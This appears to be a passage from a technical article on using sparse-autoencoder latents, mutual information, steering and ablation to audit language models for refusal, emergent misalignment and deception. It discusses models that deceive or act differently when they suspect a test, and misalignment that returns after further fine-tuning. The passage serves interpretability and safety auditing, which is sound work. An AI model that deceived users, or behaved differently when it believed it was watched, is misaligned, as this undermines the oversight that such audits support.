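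An apology latent was in the top twenty of all three rankings and fired on 97% of refusals. Steering with it never made the model open with an apology, even at strengths that were more than enough for latent 2191. From the rankings alone, a researcher would have had little reason to treat the two latents differently.

The search for a confabulation latent failed. The latents most strongly associated with wrong answers reflected topic, phrasing and the format of an attempted answer. Kazei suggests that this model attempts an answer by default, so a confabulation is just an attempt made without the necessary fact. But the autoencoder explained only half of the variance in the activations, so it could have missed a signal that the model has.

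### What mutual information would have changed

Mutual information does not depend on the direction of a change, so one ranking would have covered both the toxic persona latent and the assistant latents. It also does not depend on scale, so a latent with small activations can rank highly if they change reliably.

Mutual information ignores scale, which is a drawback when the label is which of two models produced the activations. Suppose a latent's average activation over a response is always between 0.50 and 0.51 in the original model and between 0.52 and 0.53 in the misaligned one. The latent has one bit of mutual information with the label, the maximum possible, although the change is probably too small to affect behaviour. A latent that fires strongly on half of the misaligned model's responses and never in the original has only 0.31 bits. Fine-tuning can shift many latents slightly, so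 trivial changes might fill the top of a list ranked by mutual information.

The samples are also small. Running 44 prompts through two models gives 88 samples. The chi-squared calculation used earlier, which is rough at this size, puts the highest score expected by chance among 2.1 million latents at about 0.21 bits.

For hallucination, conditional mutual information would be more useful because it measures what each neuron adds to the others. A set chosen this way might beat random sets at larger sizes, where *NeuroActiSep*'s ranking does not. Estimating it for more than a few neurons would require approximations such as JMI.

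Steering identified latent 2191 as the one that starts a refusal, but neither quantity would have. The latent fired on every refusal and 49% of wrong answers. Treated as an on/off variable, it has 0.22 bits of mutual information with the refusal-or-wrong-answer label, which has an entropy of 0.84 bits. Three other latents distinguished refusals from wrong answers better.

### Why dependence on a label is not cause

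A unit can depend on a label because both depend on the topic. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) screened a model that controls a robot arm. For each of 2,048 latents, they took the 30 attempts on which it was most active and counted how many succeeded. Latent 467 had 29 failures, and its automatic description concerns putting two moka pots on a stove. The robot succeeded at that task only 12% of the time, so a latent that merely recognised the task would have about 26 failures in its top 30. Task identity is a weaker explanation for latent 480, whose 29 failures came from four different tasks.

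The length of an attempt could also create an association between a latent's score and failure. Rogers and colleagues score a latent by its highest 40-step average during the attempt. Failed attempts run to the 520-step limit while successful ones end earlier, so failed attempts have more 40-step windows in which the average could be high. Their screen included no interventions that could separate these explanations.

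To measure such confounds, Kazei used several simple classifiers to predict the label from the input text alone. On Qwen3 1.7B, a probe for whether the answer would be correct was at most 3 percentage points more accurate than the best text classifier. The probe for refusal was 7.4 points more accurate, so the activations contained information about refusal that these classifiers could not extract from the question.

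Style is harder to rule out because several of the ten latents that Wang and colleagues found concern sarcasm, and a sarcastic answer can look malicious to a grader. Their grading rules therefore put satirical and absurd answers in a separate category.

A judge's mistakes can easily outweigh the signal when a behaviour is rare. In the running example of 2,000 transcripts, suppose the judge correctly marks all 20 deceptive ones but also marks 20 that are honest but sarcastic. Its error rate is only 1%, but half of its positive labels are wrong. A latent that fires on exactly those 20 sarcastic transcripts has 0.061 bits of mutual information with the judge's label. Latent A, which fires on 16 of the deceptive transcripts, has 0.020 bits if it fires on none of the sarcastic ones.

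A permutation test would not reveal the mistake, because the sarcasm latent really does depend on the judge's label. Steering with the latent could also seem to confirm the result if the same judge graded the answers. An auditor needs a second judge that makes different errors, or people to check a sample. Kazei had Gemini 3.1 Pro, with web search, relabel all 784 answers. Its chance-corrected agreement with the original judge was 0.78, where 1 is perfect.

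Models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested, and they may behave differently when they do. Suppose a model suspects a test in 1,920 of the 2,000 transcripts, and all 20 deceptions are among the other 80. A latent for suspicion would have 0.048 bits of mutual information with deception, more than latent A, because it is inactive whenever the model deceives. It would help predict deception without playing a part in producing it.

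If the model represented every transcript as a possible test, the latent that tracks suspected tests would have no mutual information with the label, but all of the screen's results might apply only to how the model behaves under observation.

### A validation sequence

A study from particle physics shows how to check candidates in order. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, examined a transformer that processes light pulses from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. Their data are simulated and their labels come from measured quantities such as brightness, so they avoid the errors of a language-model judge. They used an autoencoder with 1,024 latents and fixed their thresholds before each evaluation. The sequence was:

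1. **Separate the data.** Use different events to train the autoencoder, find candidates, confirm them and run interventions.
2. **Find candidates.** Rank latents by AUROC for a concept, and require at least 0.75 for a primary candidate.
3. **Match the groups.** Recalculate the AUROC after matching positive and negative events on other properties, such as total brightness and number of pulses.
4. **Confirm.** Test the surviving latents on new events without changing the thresholds.
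5. **Ablate.** Set the latent to zero and compare the effect with that of ablating 20 other latents that fire about as often.
6. **Repeat.** Run the analysis on autoencoders trained from other random seeds.

The table shows four candidate latents for "clean" events, those with little noise. Enrichment is how many times more common clean events are among each latent's top 1% of activations than overall.

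| Latent | AUROC | Enrichment | Lowest AUROC after matching | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 0.913 | 15.4 | 0.818 | Kept |
| 1006 | 0.698 | 14.9 | 0.699 | Kept as secondary |
| 751 | 0.631 | 6.1 | 0.550 | Rejected |
| 946 | 0.601 | 15.2 | 0.510 | Rejected |

Latent 946 would have looked convincing if judged by its strongest activations, but it was barely better than chance after matching. Latent 640's AUROC on new events fell from 0.911 before matching to 0.787 after it.

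Ablating latent 640 increased the error in the neutrino's predicted direction by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 for the matched latents. Replacing the entire activation vector with its average changed the prediction by 56 degrees. So although the latent reliably indicates clean events, it has almost no effect on the predicted direction.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a small network on the same activations to predict the size of the error. Ablating latent 640 raised this prediction by about 36%, far more than the controls did. So whether a latent is causal depends on which output the researcher measures. Similarly, a latent could affect what a language model writes in its reasoning without affecting its final answer.

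The matched controls are needed because removing a frequently active latent can damage the model's output in many ways. Latent 973 fires on 41% of events and failed the matching tests, but ablating it increased the direction error by 11 to 15 degrees, and raising its activation also increased the error. It seems to support the representation generally rather than signal a particular property. In a language model, ablating such a latent might stop deception only by making the responses incoherent, so an auditor should also measure coherence and performance on unrelated tasks.

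Latents with the same role as latent 640 appeared in all four autoencoders and passed every matching test in three of them. A latent for noisy events passed every available test in only one autoencoder. An auditor who had trained just one autoencoder could not have known which result was more reliable.

Twenty deceptive transcripts are too few for this sequence. Even if the auditor trains the autoencoder on unlabelled text, dividing the 20 in the same proportions would leave about nine for finding candidates, eight for confirming them and three for ablation. Matching on topic, length and style would reduce these numbers further. A larger set of matched pairs, in which each deceptive response has an honest counterpart on the same topic, would help with both problems.

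For language models, the sequence also needs a transfer test on a different kind of data. Kazei tested probes for correct answers on new question sets without retraining them. A probe on Llama 3.2 3B kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common label, but the advantage mostly disappeared on Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B. For deception, the most important transfer is from staged tests to ordinary use, where there are fewer signs that the model is being watched.

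### How redundancy hides a cause

A unit can fail the ablation test and still be a cause. Suppose that latents U and V always fire together, each with activation 0 or 1, and that the model deceives with probability

1 / (1 + exp(5 − 10(U + V))).

When both fire, deception is almost certain. Ablating both lowers the probability of deception to 0.007, but ablating either one alone lowers it only to 0.993, so an auditor testing them one at a time would probably reject both.

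Attribution also misses the two latents, because when both are on, the probability is so close to 1 that small changes barely affect it. Each latent has an attribution of about 0.000003 nats, although ablating both would raise the log-loss by 5 nats. Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn that their approximation is poor on plateaus like this one.

Mutual information does not have this problem, because each latent predicts deception almost perfectly whether or not the other exists. Steering also works on honest transcripts, where switching on either latent raises the probability of deception from 0.007 to 0.993. This is a reason to test whether activating a unit induces the behaviour as well as whether removing the unit stops it.

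The assistant latents in OpenAI's follow-up show the opposite pattern. Increasing one restored good behaviour, but suppressing one did little harm. OpenAI interprets them as protective features rather than drivers of misalignment. If several of them protect against the same behaviour, that redundancy could explain why suppressing one has little effect.

*BLOCK-EM* provides evidence that a shortlist can be effective but incomplete. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned for more epochs, misalignment returned despite the penalty. Replacing the penalised layer's activations with the original model's during generation eliminated it again, so the misalignment still depended on that layer. A new screen found other latents there that could steer misalignment, and penalising both sets kept it lower. Further training may have created some of these routes through the layer.

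An auditor can look for redundant causes by ablating latents in groups. A shortlist of 20 has only 190 pairs to test, but a cause with five copies would survive the removal of any four, so ablating the whole shortlist first is better. If the behaviour stops, the auditor can restore one latent at a time to see which bring it back. In the example, restoring either U or V would bring it back.

Groups of latents need controls of the same size and with similar firing rates, because ablating more latents does more general damage. In the neutrino study, ablating a family of 194 latents associated with clean events had no meaningful effect on the predicted direction in three of the four autoencoders. In the other, it changed the direction by about 10 degrees, because the family happened to include a latent that the autoencoder needed for accurate reconstruction.
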